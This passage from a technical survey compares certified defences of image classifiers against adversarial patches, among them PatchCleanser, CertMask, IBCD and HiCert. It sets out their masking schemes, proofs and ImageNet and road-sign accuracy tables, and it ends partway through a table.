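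Part of the gain comes from the network. PatchCleanser's transformer has 84.8% accuracy without a defence, and PatchGuard could not use it because PatchGuard requires a network with a small receptive field. But PatchCleanser also does well with an ordinary convolutional network, reaching 81.6% clean and 53.0% certified accuracy with a ResNet. ViP's recovery method, which votes over narrow strips, reached only 40.3% certified accuracy with a transformer about as accurate as PatchCleanser's.

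PatchCleanser's clean accuracy stays within one percentage point of the undefended network's because a wrong label under one mask rarely changes the output. On a clean image, the defence returns a wrong minority label only if the network still predicts that label whichever second mask is added. Minority Reports and PatchCensor would raise a false alarm on many of the images where one mask produces a wrong label.

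Xiang and colleagues tested the defence on six datasets. The table shows the vision transformer's results with and without masked training, in which they hid two 128×128 squares at random positions in each training image. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Patch, share of pixels | Without masked training | With masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.6% / 59.4% | 83.9% / 62.1% |
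| ImageNette | 2% | 99.3% / 94.2% | 99.6% / 96.4% |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 2% | 99.6% / 96.3% | 99.6% / 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 97.9% / 77.5% | 98.7% / 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small images) | 2.4% | 91.5% / 54.2% | 92.7% / 69.2% |
| SVHN (digits from house numbers) | 2.4% | 96.3% / 18.4% | 97.8% / 71.7% |

Masked training made little difference on ImageNet, but on SVHN it nearly quadrupled certified accuracy. A digit can become unreadable or look like another digit when a mask hides one stroke. Road signs have the same problem. Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German road signs with normally trained networks, even though it correctly classified at least 93.8% of clean images.

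Certification rates on ImageNet also varied widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of the images of screens and of Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed. Larger objects were generally easier to certify, since a 32×32 patch can cover a small object completely. But classes with objects of similar size also differed, so size can't be the whole explanation.

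Certified accuracy falls gradually as the patch grows. With 36 masks, it was 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. For the larger patch, each mask is 130 pixels wide, and two masks can hide nearly two thirds of the image. Clean accuracy was still above 80%.

Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with patches optimised against the undefended transformer, to see how much the certificate underestimates PatchCleanser's robustness. The stronger of two attacks, which used 200 optimisation steps and ten patch locations, made the transformer misclassify every image. PatchCleanser still classified 69.9% of them correctly and certified 63.6%. Its accuracy under the best possible attack on these images must therefore lie between those figures. An attack designed to defeat double masking might bring it closer to 63.6%.

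*PatchDEMUX* (2025) builds on PatchCleanser, which it calls the state of the art among certified defences that return a single label. It adapts double masking to classifiers that assign several labels to one image.

### Minority Reports with the same masks

Xiang and colleagues also ran Minority Reports on ImageNet with the same masks, transformer and 2% patch they used for PatchCleanser. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images, 12.2 points more than PatchCleanser.

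The 74.3% is the share of images certified for detection, and the 62.1% is the share certified for recovery. An attacker may be able to cause an alarm on every image certified for detection, so the higher figure does not make Minority Reports the more robust defence.

The two figures differ mostly because they rest on different conditions. As in Huang and colleagues' comparison, the adapted Minority Reports presumably tests one-mask agreement, here with a confidence threshold. One-mask agreement requires the correct label under all 36 single masks, and two-mask agreement also requires it under all 630 pairs. Every image that passes the two-mask test therefore also passes the one-mask test if the threshold is low enough. On this reading, about 12% of ImageNet images keep their correct label under any single mask but lose it under some pair. For these images, the defender can prove that an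 attack won't go undetected, but not that the defence will return the correct label.

The 74.3% also comes with more false alarms, which lower clean accuracy. At a threshold that gave about 84% clean accuracy, close to PatchCleanser's, Minority Reports certified only about 60% of images. A defender who cannot tolerate many false alarms therefore loses little or no certified accuracy by choosing recovery.

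### Several patches and unknown shapes

The proof of double masking requires only that some mask in the set hides everything the attacker changed. A defender can therefore prepare for other attacks by changing only the mask set.

In their PatchGuard paper, Xiang and colleagues had suggested handling several patches by masking one region that contains them all, which may be most of the image if the patches are far apart. PatchCleanser instead treats each combination of K masks as a single mask, where K is the number of patches. At least one combination hides all the patches. Certification has to check pairs of combinations, so up to 2K masks are applied at once.

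The number of views grows quickly. With 36 basic masks and two patches, the first round needs 666 views instead of 36. Certification needs every combination of up to four masks:

36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905 = 66,711 views.

Xiang and colleagues therefore used fewer and larger masks in this experiment, which they name as a major cause of the lower accuracy.

When the patch's shape is unknown, the defense needs masks of several shapes. If the attacker may use any rectangle covering at most 1% of a 224×224 image, or 501 pixels, the patch could be a strip spanning the image's full width or its full height. A single mask shape would therefore have to cover the whole image. Six shapes are enough because a taller rectangle has to be narrower.

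| Height of the patch in pixels | Greatest possible width | Shape that covers it (height × width) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 224 | 5 × 224 |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12 × 83 |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23 × 38 |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39 × 20 |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84 × 12 |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224 × 5 |

The defender builds a covering mask set for each of the six shapes and runs double masking with the sets combined. Xiang and colleagues tested both extensions on 500 random images per dataset. The table gives the certified accuracies.

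| Attack | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the pixels | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Any rectangle, up to 1% | 49.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| One square, 2% of the pixels | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

Both extensions lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet by about 18 points. Each figure comes from a sample of 500 images and has a margin of error of about four points, so the loss is real but its exact size is uncertain. Clean accuracy hardly fell. On ImageNet it was slightly higher with the defense set up for arbitrary rectangles than for squares (85.4% compared with 84.2%), probably because a wrong minority label has to persist under more second masks.

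Detection seems to lose less certified accuracy than recovery. Zhou and colleagues used the same rectangle masks for certified detection on 5,000 ImageNet images, with arbitrary rectangles and with two squares, and reported that certified accuracy dropped by less than 4% in each case. False alarms rose by 8.5% for the rectangles and 14.1% for the two squares. Their two squares covered 1% of the image in total and Xiang and colleagues' covered 2%, so only the rectangle results are close to comparable.

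These extensions still require a limit on the patch's area. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) criticises masking defences for this, arguing that a defender in practice may not know the size. With PatchCleanser, the defender can at least overestimate it. When Xiang and colleagues chose masks for a patch with four times the actual area, clean accuracy barely changed. Certified accuracy fell but was still well above that of the earlier recovery defences.

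### When an alarm is enough

Detection is useful if somebody can respond to the alarm. An automatic passport gate can send a traveller to an officer, and a photo-screening service can pass a suspicious upload to a moderator. In these cases, detection protects more images than recovery and needs no second round of masking.

A driverless car has nobody to respond when a sticker on a road sign triggers an alarm. Taking another picture is unlikely to help, because the sticker is still there. The car needs the correct label, which only recovery can guarantee.

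However, PatchCleanser gives no warning when it fails. It returns a label for every image, including the 37.9% of ImageNet test images for which it has no certificate. A defender could add a warning without extra computation by reporting whether the first-round labels disagreed. On an image with two-mask agreement, the defence would still return the correct label under attack. On an image with only one-mask agreement, it might return a wrong label, but any wrong label would come with the warning.

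## Choosing masks and training models to agree under them, 2023 to 2026

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks, so one wrong label among 666 masked views prevents certification. A defender can certify more images by training the classifier on the masks that cause these errors or by choosing masks that hide less of the picture, and researchers have tried both since 2023.

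### Training on the most harmful masks

PatchCleanser trained its network on images with two 128×128 masks at random positions. Many of these masks cover only background, and the network learns little from them. But the certificate depends on the pair of masks that most harms the prediction.

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, therefore look for that pair during training. For each training image x with label y, they want the pair of masks M and N with the highest loss

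ℓ(f(x_{M,N}), y),

where the loss ℓ measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label. The usual loss is −log q, where q is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. If even the worst pair has a loss below log 2, the true class has a probability above one half under every pair, and the image satisfies two-mask agreement.

With 36 masks, an exhaustive search means classifying each training image 666 times at every step. The method, Greedy Cutout, searches in two rounds instead:

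1. Classify the image under each mask alone and keep the mask with the highest loss.
2. Add each of the other masks to it, one at a time, and keep the pair with the highest loss.

The search takes 36 + 35 = 71 passes through the network. With nine masks it takes 9 + 8 = 17, compared with 45 for all pairs. A version with masks of several sizes takes 26. The network then trains on the view the search found.

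The search still takes a lot of compute. An ordinary training step consists of one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. By that rule of thumb, a step with 71 extra forward passes takes about 25 times as much compute as an ordinary step, and a step with 17 extra takes about 7 times as much. Trying all 666 views would take more than 200 times as much.

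The greedy search can miss the worst pair. Suppose three masks A, B and C produce these losses:

```
one mask       A      0.5     B      0.4     C      0.4
two masks      A + B  0.7     A + C  0.7     B + C  2.0
```

The search keeps A after the first round, so it never tries B and C together. This could happen with a photograph of a bicycle if B and C each hide one wheel. The network may need only one wheel to recognise the bicycle, but it has trouble when both are hidden.

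On ImageNet, Greedy Cutout raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% with random masks to 62.3%. Xiang and colleagues had reported 59.0% with random masks, so the gain over the published figure is slightly smaller. For the version with several mask sizes, *CertMask* quotes 64.9% certified and 82.4% clean accuracy against a 2% patch. PatchCleanser's original figures were 62.1% and 83.9%, so some of the gain in certified accuracy came from accepting lower clean accuracy.

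### Road signs and the masks over their centres

Saxena and colleagues use less compute by avoiding the search. They train on random pairs from the defence's own 36 masks, choosing masks near the centre more often because a road sign's digits or symbol are there.

They first measured how a single mask affected the error of a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Masks at the border raised the error to about 3%, but each of the four central masks raised it to between 50% and 59%. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test images. A 30 sign looks the same as an 80 sign when the digits are hidden.

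Mask-aware training masks every image in every batch, using two draws from a set of 36 masks. The first draw is uniform. The second is from the 16 interior masks half the time and from all 36 otherwise. About 85% of training images therefore get at least one interior mask, compared with 69% if both draws were uniform. The two draws pick the same mask one time in 36, which leaves the image with only one mask.

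The experiments used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes, 26,640 training images and 12,630 test images. The small network took 32×32 images and was tested against 5×5 patches. A ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, took 128×128 images and was tested against 20×20 patches. Saxena and colleagues evaluated both on the same 2,000 test images.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, double masking | Certified accuracy |
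|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network | mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from the choice of masks, because the comparison networks had no masked training, whereas Xiang and colleagues normally fine-tune with random squares. On house numbers, training with random squares alone had nearly quadrupled PatchCleanser's certified accuracy. Saxena and colleagues did not test random squares or Greedy Cutout on road signs, and they trained each network only once.

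They also attacked each test image with a patch at a random location, optimised for 100 steps against the undefended network. With ordinary training, double masking lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on the attacked images from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the network misread so many masked views. After mask-aware training, double masking raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%. The attack did not take the defence into account, so a stronger one could reduce the 85.7% towards the certified 60.0%.

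### Why training needs no new proof

Neither training method changes the masks, the decision rule or the certification test. The proof of double masking holds for any deterministic classifier, however it was trained, and requires only that the finished network label all the masked views correctly.

The greedy search doesn't have to find the true worst pair, because the certification test still checks that pair after training, and the image gets no certificate if the label is wrong. The defender has to rerun the test after retraining, since an image certified with the old weights may lose its certificate with the new ones.

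The proof requires little of the classifier. Even a network that labels every picture "stop" satisfies two-mask agreement on every photograph of a stop sign, and those certificates are valid. It gets no certificates on any other sign, so its certified accuracy over the whole test set is low.

### CertMask's repeated covers

*CertMask*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, changes the mask set and the decision rule instead of the training. It hides every possible patch under at least k masks and drops the second round of masking. Its reported certified accuracy is up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

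The construction starts from the centre of the patch. Along one axis, let the patch be 2r pixels wide with its centre at C, and let a mask of width M start at x. The first theorem states that the mask covers the patch if and only if

x + r ≤ C ≤ x + M − r.

Each mask therefore handles a range of centres M − 2r pixels long. If these ranges lie end to end, every patch has at least one mask over it. To get k covers, CertMask writes k as a product a × b and places the masks a times as densely along one axis and b times as densely along the other. For a square image of width L, this takes

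⌈aL/(M − 2r)⌉ × ⌈bL/(M − 2r)⌉

masks. (CertMask calls this offset tiling. Its alternative, replicated tiling, uses the same single-cover set k times.)

Another theorem gives a lower bound of k⌈L²/(M − 2r)²⌉ masks for any set with k covers. This bound is too high. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch, 64-pixel masks and k = 1, it requires 49 masks, but PatchCleanser covers every patch with 36 masks of that size. The bound counts patch centres up to the image's edge, where part of the patch would lie outside the image, and it treats pixels as points on a continuous line. CertMask's own sets still cover every patch, so the mistake affects only the claim that they are as small as possible.

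The number of classifier calls in CertMask grows linearly with the number of masks n, whereas PatchCleanser may need about n²/2 calls. But CertMask uses many more masks. Its main ImageNet experiment uses 48-pixel masks against a 2% patch, with k = 3 × 2 = 6. The formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, each requiring one call per image. PatchCleanser needs at most 666 calls, and its challenger version, which was already linear, needs at most 71. CertMask reports no running times.

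### The decision rule against a worst-case attacker

After classifying all the masked views, CertMask applies this rule:

1. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, return that class as the certified prediction.
3. Otherwise, return the most common class.

If the classifier labels a photograph of a stop sign correctly in all 1,176 views, and exactly six masks hide the patch, the attacker can't change those six labels but can choose all the others in the worst case.

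| What the attacker does | Views labelled "stop" | Views labelled "speed limit" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes all 1,170 labels | 6 | 1,170 | stop |
| Changes all but one of them | 7 | 1,169 | speed limit |
| Changes only six labels | 1,170 | 6 | speed limit |

The rule returns the correct label only in the first row. In the second, the true label appears k + 1 times, so no label appears exactly k times and the rule returns the majority label. In the third, the false label appears exactly k times, so the rule returns it, although 1,170 views have the correct label.

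An attacker might produce the second row by accident. In the MNIST attack by McCoyd and colleagues, some views that hid only part of the patch also kept the correct label. If more than six views keep the correct label here, the rule returns the majority label, which is the attacker's.

The theorems also guarantee only that at least k masks cover the patch, while the rule requires exactly k. In the main ImageNet setting, a 32-pixel patch centred 24 pixels from the top and left edges fits under four mask positions on one axis and three on the other, so twelve masks cover it. If the attacker changes the labels predicted under all the other masks, "stop" appears twelve times and the rule returns "speed limit".

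The four-mask example for PatchCleanser showed that no rule can recover the label from one round of masks if the attacker controls every view in which the patch is visible. CertMask could avoid this problem only by limiting what the attacker can do. Its rule would work, for example, if exactly k masks covered each patch and the patch always produced the same wrong label in all the remaining views, provided there were not also k of those views. But CertMask assumes only that the defender knows the patch's size, and states that it assumes nothing about how the attacker makes or places the patch. Its four theorems concern how masks cover patches and how many masks this takes, and none proves that the returned label is correct.

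CertMask therefore does not certify recovery, and its figures should not be compared with PatchCleanser's as if it did.

### What CertMask's accuracy probably measures

For a vision transformer on ImageNet and a 2% patch, CertMask reports 75.5% certified accuracy, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's 62.1%. With a ResNet, the gap is 16.8 points. The paper describes certified accuracy as the share of images for which a certification procedure verifies that no patch can change the prediction, but it does not spell out the procedure.

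The results appear to come from a test of one-mask agreement. Using six copies of every mask gives exactly the same certified accuracy as using each mask once, 78.6% against a 3% patch. This is expected under one-mask agreement, because a copied mask gives the same label again. When the six covers come from different masks, certified accuracy falls to 74.0%. This also fits, because more views then have to agree. The 75.5% figure is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports reached with PatchCleanser's masks and the 74.6% that ViP reached, both for detection.

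If this reading is right, a defender can still use CertMask's masks for certified detection by replacing its decision rule with one that raises an alarm whenever the labels disagree. The comparison with Minority Reports would then suggest a gain of about one point, possibly because the masks are smaller, hiding 4.6% of the image instead of 8.2%.

The decision rule also explains why clean accuracy against a 3% patch rises from 82.0% at k = 1 to 84.5% at k = 6. A single error on a clean image is enough for the rule to return a wrong label at k = 1, whereas at k = 6 the wrong label has to appear exactly six times. CertMask attributes the rise to a larger k needing fewer masks, but its formula gives more masks as k grows.

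The figures for large patches are also doubtful. CertMask reports about 66.8% certified accuracy against a 130-pixel patch, which would need masks more than 130 pixels wide. But it also finds that accuracy falls as masks grow, and another of its experiments reaches only 62% with 120-pixel masks. It reports nearly 0% for PatchCleanser against a 130-pixel patch, whereas *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* reports 15.6% at 131 pixels.

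CertMask cites Minority Reports (2020) as evidence that more covers improve robustness, although the nine covers in Minority Reports served to limit false alarms. Minority Reports let only neighbouring views support a label together, whereas CertMask counts labels wherever they occur in the grid, so six unrelated errors have the same effect as six neighbouring views that all hide the patch. CertMask also drops the alarm, which the proof for Minority Reports relied on.

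### Searching for an unknown patch size

All these mask sets depend on an assumed patch size. PatchDEMUX takes an upper estimate of the size as an input, and CertMask leaves unknown sizes to future work. IBCD, the iterative method of 2023, tries to measure the patch in the attacked image and passes the result to an existing defence such as PatchCleanser.

The search starts with masks large enough to hide any patch the method allows for:

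1. Classify the unmasked image, then classify it under each of the largest masks. If all the labels match, treat the image as clean.
2. Otherwise, take each masked view whose label differs from that of the unmasked image and add every second mask of the same size. If the label never changes, accept it as the true one.
3. Reduce the mask size and repeat the test. As long as some view keeps the true label under every second mask, assume that the masks still hide the patch.
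4. When no view does, return the previous mask size as the estimate.

To save time, the search tries only the smaller masks that overlap a larger one already found to hide the patch. On CIFAR-10 this cut the number of searches for a 7-pixel patch from 286 to 138.

IBCD assumes that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image, so that the largest masks will hide it. It also requires the classifier to be correct with two of these masks applied at once, which can leave little of the image visible.

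The method also assumes that the classifier gives a wrong label whenever at least one pixel of the patch is visible. This assumption helps the defender, even though it sounds like the worst case, because the labels change as soon as the mask is too small to cover the patch. An attacker could do better with a patch that sometimes has no effect on the label.

Suppose the patch is 50 pixels wide and the search tries masks of 80, 60, 40 and 20 pixels. At 40 pixels, the attacker lets one masked view keep the label "stop" whichever second mask is added, so the search treats the mask as hiding the patch. At 20 pixels, the attacker changes the label of every view to "speed limit", so the search returns 40. PatchCleanser's usual 36 masks for a 40-pixel patch are 70 pixels wide and start 31 pixels apart. None hides a 50-pixel patch that starts at pixel 25 on both axes. If the attacker changes the label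 of all 36 views to "speed limit", PatchCleanser returns that label. Fixed masks prevent this manipulation because the attacker can't influence their size.

The experiments did not test such an attacker, because the simulated patches always misled the classifier when any part was visible. On ImageNet, the search overestimated the patch's size every time, because it moved the masks in steps of 40 pixels and so needed masks much wider than the patch to guarantee that one would cover it. The table shows PatchCleanser's certified accuracy with the true size and with the estimate.

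| True patch width | Estimated width | Certified accuracy, true width | Certified accuracy, estimated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51 | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| 50 | 85 | 53.2% | 31.9% |
| 70 | 107 | 43.4% | 22.9% |
| 90 | 131 | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| 110 | 141 | 22.0% | 9.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than four points in each case. The estimates did more harm on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-50 and 3-pixel patches, the average estimate was more than 8 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.8%. The CIFAR-10 results for a vision transformer are weak evidence about the search, because that network's clean accuracy was only 10% to 13%, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

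### When the patch is larger than expected

PatchCleanser's standard 64-pixel masks, placed 33 pixels apart, cover every patch up to 32 pixels wide. The next table, calculated from the mask positions, gives the share of patch positions on a 224-pixel image where at least one of the 36 masks still hides the whole patch.

| Patch width in pixels | Positions where a mask hides the patch |
|---|---|
| 32 | 100% |
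| 33 | 95.9% |
| 40 | 65.7% |
| 48 | 33.2% |
| 64 | 0.1% |
| 65 | 0% |

One extra pixel leaves only 4.1% of positions uncovered, but the attacker needs just one. A patch there is visible in every masked view, and in the worst case the attacker can make the model give every view the same wrong label. PatchCensor and ViP would return that label without an alarm, and PatchCleanser would return it after the first round without applying a second mask.

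With Clipped BagNet, a larger patch affects more positions in the feature grid than the certificate allowed for, but it still cannot change the prediction if the true class has a wide enough lead.

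## HiCert in 2025 and images whose masked predictions disagree

Under one-mask agreement, an image can't be certified if the classifier mislabels even one of its 36 masked views. HiCert certifies many of these images by also checking how confident the classifier was in the wrong label. Zhou and colleagues posted the method online in 2025, and the journal version appeared a year later as *HiCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). HiCert certifies many more images than one-mask agreement does, but it also raises an alarm on many more unattacked images.

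### Images that agreement cannot certify

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a stop sign "stop" under 35 masks and "speed limit" under one. An attacker places a patch where only that one mask hides it, and makes the classifier return "speed limit" for the unmasked image and the other 35 masked views. All the labels now agree, so the defense raises no alarm.

No rule based on labels alone can fix this, because the attacked photograph produces the same labels as a clean photograph of a speed-limit sign. A defence that raised an alarm on one would also do so on the other. Zhou and colleagues show a real case from the German road-sign dataset. The classifier classifies a 50 km/h sign correctly but predicts 100 km/h under some masks, and a patch makes it predict 100 km/h in every view.

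Almost every image that the classifier gets wrong without a mask also gets a wrong label under at least one mask. The network in the main HiCert experiments misclassifies 8,751 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. A search of these, using masks for patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide, found one image with a correct label under every mask, and none with the masks for 32-pixel patches. This is not surprising, because hiding a small part of the picture would have to correct the mistake no matter which part was hidden.

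A patch can do harm even when the classifier already mislabels the clean image. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a sign warning of a cliff that the classifier mistakes for a "no limit" sign. If the masked views of the clean image disagree, the disagreement raises an alarm and the system can treat the image with care. An attacker can remove the alarm with a patch that keeps the wrong label and makes the masked views agree with it. PatchCensor's certificate does not cover this attack, because the label never changes.

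### Two rules and one threshold

HiCert uses a covering mask set, any classifier f and a confidence threshold τ between 0 and 1. Here, conf(x) is the classifier's confidence in the label f(x).

The defence raises an alarm on an input x if at least one mask M gives

f(x_M) ≠ f(x), or f(x_M) = f(x) with conf(x_M) < τ.

It therefore stays silent only when every masked view has the same label as the whole image, with a confidence of at least τ.

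A clean image x with true label y gets a certificate if

conf(x_M) < τ for every mask M with f(x_M) ≠ y.

HiCert's condition allows the classifier to be wrong on some masked views as long as it is never confidently wrong. An image with no wrong masked predictions meets this condition, so HiCert certifies every image that one-mask agreement with the true label certifies.

To prove that the certificate holds, take any patched version x′ that the classifier mislabels, so f(x′) ≠ y. Some mask H covers the patch. The image masked with H has the same pixels before and after the attack, so its label and confidence are unchanged.

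If that label is y, it differs from f(x′), and the disagreement raises an alarm. If the label is wrong, the attacker can avoid a disagreement by making f(x′) match it, but the certificate guarantees that the label's confidence is below τ, which also raises an alarm. Every harmful patched version of a certified image therefore raises an alarm.

No sound certification rule could certify more images under this alarm rule if the attacker has full control over every view in which the patch is visible. Suppose the classifier is wrong under mask M with a confidence of τ or more. The attacker puts the patch where only M hides it, and makes the classifier assign the same wrong label to the whole image and all the other views with high confidence. All the labels then agree with high enough confidence, so the defence returns the wrong label.

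### One stop sign with numbers

Suppose τ is 0.8 and the classifier labels a clean stop sign "stop" under 33 of the 36 masks. Under the other three it predicts "speed limit", with confidences of 0.45, 0.62 and 0.71. All three are below 0.8, so HiCert certifies the image.

The next table shows what happens with no patch and under three attacks. In each attack, only one mask hides the patch, and the attacker can choose any label and confidence for every other masked prediction.

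| Attack | Whole image | View that hides the patch | Other 35 views | One-mask agreement | HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stop, 0.93 | no patch | both labels occur | alarm | alarm |
| Aims for "speed limit", hidden under a "stop" view | speed limit, 0.99 | stop, 0.90 | speed limit, 0.99 | alarm | alarm |
| Aims for "yield", hidden under the 0.71 view | yield, 0.99 | speed limit, 0.71 | yield, 0.99 | alarm | alarm |
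| Aims for "speed limit", hidden under the 0.71 view | speed limit, 0.99 | speed limit, 0.71 | speed limit, 0.99 | no alarm | alarm |

Only the last attack gets past one-mask agreement. HiCert detects it because the attacker cannot raise the 0.71. If τ were 0.7, the image would have no certificate and the same attack would succeed.

The clean photograph also causes an alarm under either rule, as does every image that HiCert certifies but one-mask agreement does not. Such an image has at least one wrong masked prediction with low confidence. The disagreement causes the alarm if that prediction differs from the label predicted for the whole image, and the low confidence causes it if the two match.

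### PatchGuard++ with the threshold reversed

PatchGuard++ also compares the confidence of masked predictions with a threshold τ, but it ignores predictions below the threshold, while HiCert treats low confidence as a reason to raise an alarm. Raising τ therefore reduces the number of alarms and certificates in PatchGuard++ and increases both in HiCert.

Zhou and colleagues ran both rules on the same network, a masked autoencoder with 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and used PatchCleanser's 36 masks for a 32-pixel patch. Their version of PatchGuard++ masks the image, whereas the original masks the features of a BagNet. At any τ, the correctly classified images fall into the same three groups for both defences. The shares are percentages of all test images at τ = 0.8.

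| Masked predictions | Share | PatchGuard++ | HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct and confident | 42.4% | label, with certificate | label, with certificate |
| Some below τ, none confidently wrong | 39.6% | label, no certificate | alarm, with certificate |
| At least one confidently wrong | 0.5% | alarm, no certificate | alarm, no certificate |

PatchGuard++ returns the correct label for 82.0% of clean images without an alarm and certifies 42.4%. For HiCert the two numbers change places.

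At τ = 0 both rules reduce to one-mask agreement. At τ = 1 both are useless, because PatchGuard++ never raises an alarm and certifies nothing, while HiCert raises an alarm on every input and certifies every image.

### Results on ImageNet

The table below gives the remaining ImageNet results for the masked autoencoder and a 32-pixel patch. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images, and the last is a percentage of the correctly classified ones.

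| Defence | Correct and certified | Correct, certified and no alarm | Wrong label, no alarm | False alarms on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 6.6% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 3.7% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 2.7% | 30.9% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 51.5% | 1.8% | 37.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 1.1% | 48.6% |
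| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 83.4% |

At τ = 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy is 12.7 points higher than that of one-mask agreement. The images behind this gain raise alarms under both methods, but HiCert also guarantees that no patch can turn the alarm off and leave a wrong label. However, HiCert raises alarms on another 26.9% of the test images, which one-mask agreement labels correctly and certifies without an alarm.

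At lower thresholds, HiCert loses fewer alarm-free correct labels for each point of certified accuracy it gains. At τ = 0.5, it gains 8.6 points of certified accuracy and loses 7.9 points of alarm-free correct labels. Raising τ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.4 points to the gain and 28.7 points to the loss.

At τ = 0.8, HiCert also certifies about two thirds of the misclassified images, bringing the total certified to 93.8% of all images. All the certified misclassified images raise an alarm even without a patch, because a patch that changes nothing is an allowed attack and the proof covers it.

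The images that remain without a certificate at τ = 0.9 are those where a mask makes the classifier confidently wrong. Zhou and colleagues found two kinds. Some contain two objects, such as a flagpole beside a church, where the classifier predicts "church" with a confidence of 0.96 once a mask hides the flag. In others, the mask hides the detail that defines the object. A combination lock with its dial hidden looks like a padlock, and the classifier predicts "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95. The masks are wider than the patch, so they also hide pixels that the attack doesn't affect, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that later methods could use those pixels.

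HiCert needs no more classifier calls than one-mask agreement, since the classifier computes the confidences anyway. With 36 masks it took 155 milliseconds per image, compared with 4 milliseconds for the undefended network. With four large masks it took 20 milliseconds, and the share of certified images hardly changed, whereas PatchCleanser lost 18 points of certified accuracy from the same reduction. HiCert is less sensitive to the change partly because it raises an alarm when a larger mask lowers the classifier's confidence, so the image stays certified.

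### Other datasets and networks

On CIFAR-100, with images enlarged to 224 pixels and a 35-pixel patch, HiCert at τ = 0.8 raised certified accuracy from 75.0% to 88.4%. On the German road signs, with a 32-pixel patch, certified accuracy rose from 74.3% to 91.7%.

Zhou and colleagues do not list the share without alarms for these two datasets, but it equals the certified accuracy they list for PatchGuard++ at the same τ, which is 52.0% for CIFAR-100 and 54.1% for the road signs. The network classifies 97.5% of clean road signs correctly, so about 45% of the correctly classified signs would cause a false alarm, compared with 24% under one-mask agreement.

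The number of false alarms at a given τ depends heavily on the network. The same calculation applies to three networks on ImageNet with a 16-pixel patch, again at τ = 0.8.

| Network | One-mask agreement, correct and certified | HiCert, correct and certified | HiCert, correct, certified and no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 71.7% | 82.1% | 45.1% |
| Vision transformer | 68.9% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
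| ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 76.7% | 51.1% |

With the vision transformer, HiCert gains 9.2 points of certified accuracy and loses only 6.8 points of alarm-free labels. With the masked autoencoder, it gains 10.4 points and loses 26.6. At a threshold of 0.8, the masked autoencoder has the best certified accuracy but also by far the most false alarms. It evidently assigns lower confidence to many of its correct predictions, so this threshold is much stricter for it.

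Zhou and colleagues emphasise that HiCert loses less certified accuracy than other methods as patches get larger. On ImageNet with the masked autoencoder, when the patch grew from 16 to 112 pixels, HiCert kept more than 90% of its certified accuracy, one-mask agreement kept 65.6% and PatchGuard++ kept 48.3%. PatchGuard++'s certified accuracy again equals the share of images that HiCert returns without an alarm, which falls from 45.1% to about 22%. Against the largest patches, HiCert certifies roughly three quarters of the test images and raises an alarm on most of those.

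### What certified accuracy counts

Before HiCert, it made little difference whether certified accuracy included images that cause alarms, because one-mask agreement gives the same figure either way. With HiCert at τ = 0.8, the two figures differ by almost 40 points.

McCoyd and colleagues count an image towards certified accuracy only if the defence, before any attack, labels it correctly and treats it as benign. Xiang and colleagues require the same for PatchGuard++, which certifies an image only if the clean version raises no alarm. Zhou and colleagues also count clean images that raise an alarm, and say their definition doesn't specify whether a certified clean image should raise one.

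Clean accuracy has a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues ignore alarms when they report it for HiCert, as Huang and colleagues did for PatchCensor. Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ instead count a false alarm as an error.

The table below restates the main ImageNet figures for patches covering 2% of the pixels. The "As published" figures use each paper's own way of counting. In the other columns, every alarm on a clean image counts as a failure.

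| Defence | Clean accuracy, as published | Clean accuracy, alarms as errors | Certified accuracy, as published | Certified accuracy, no alarm allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
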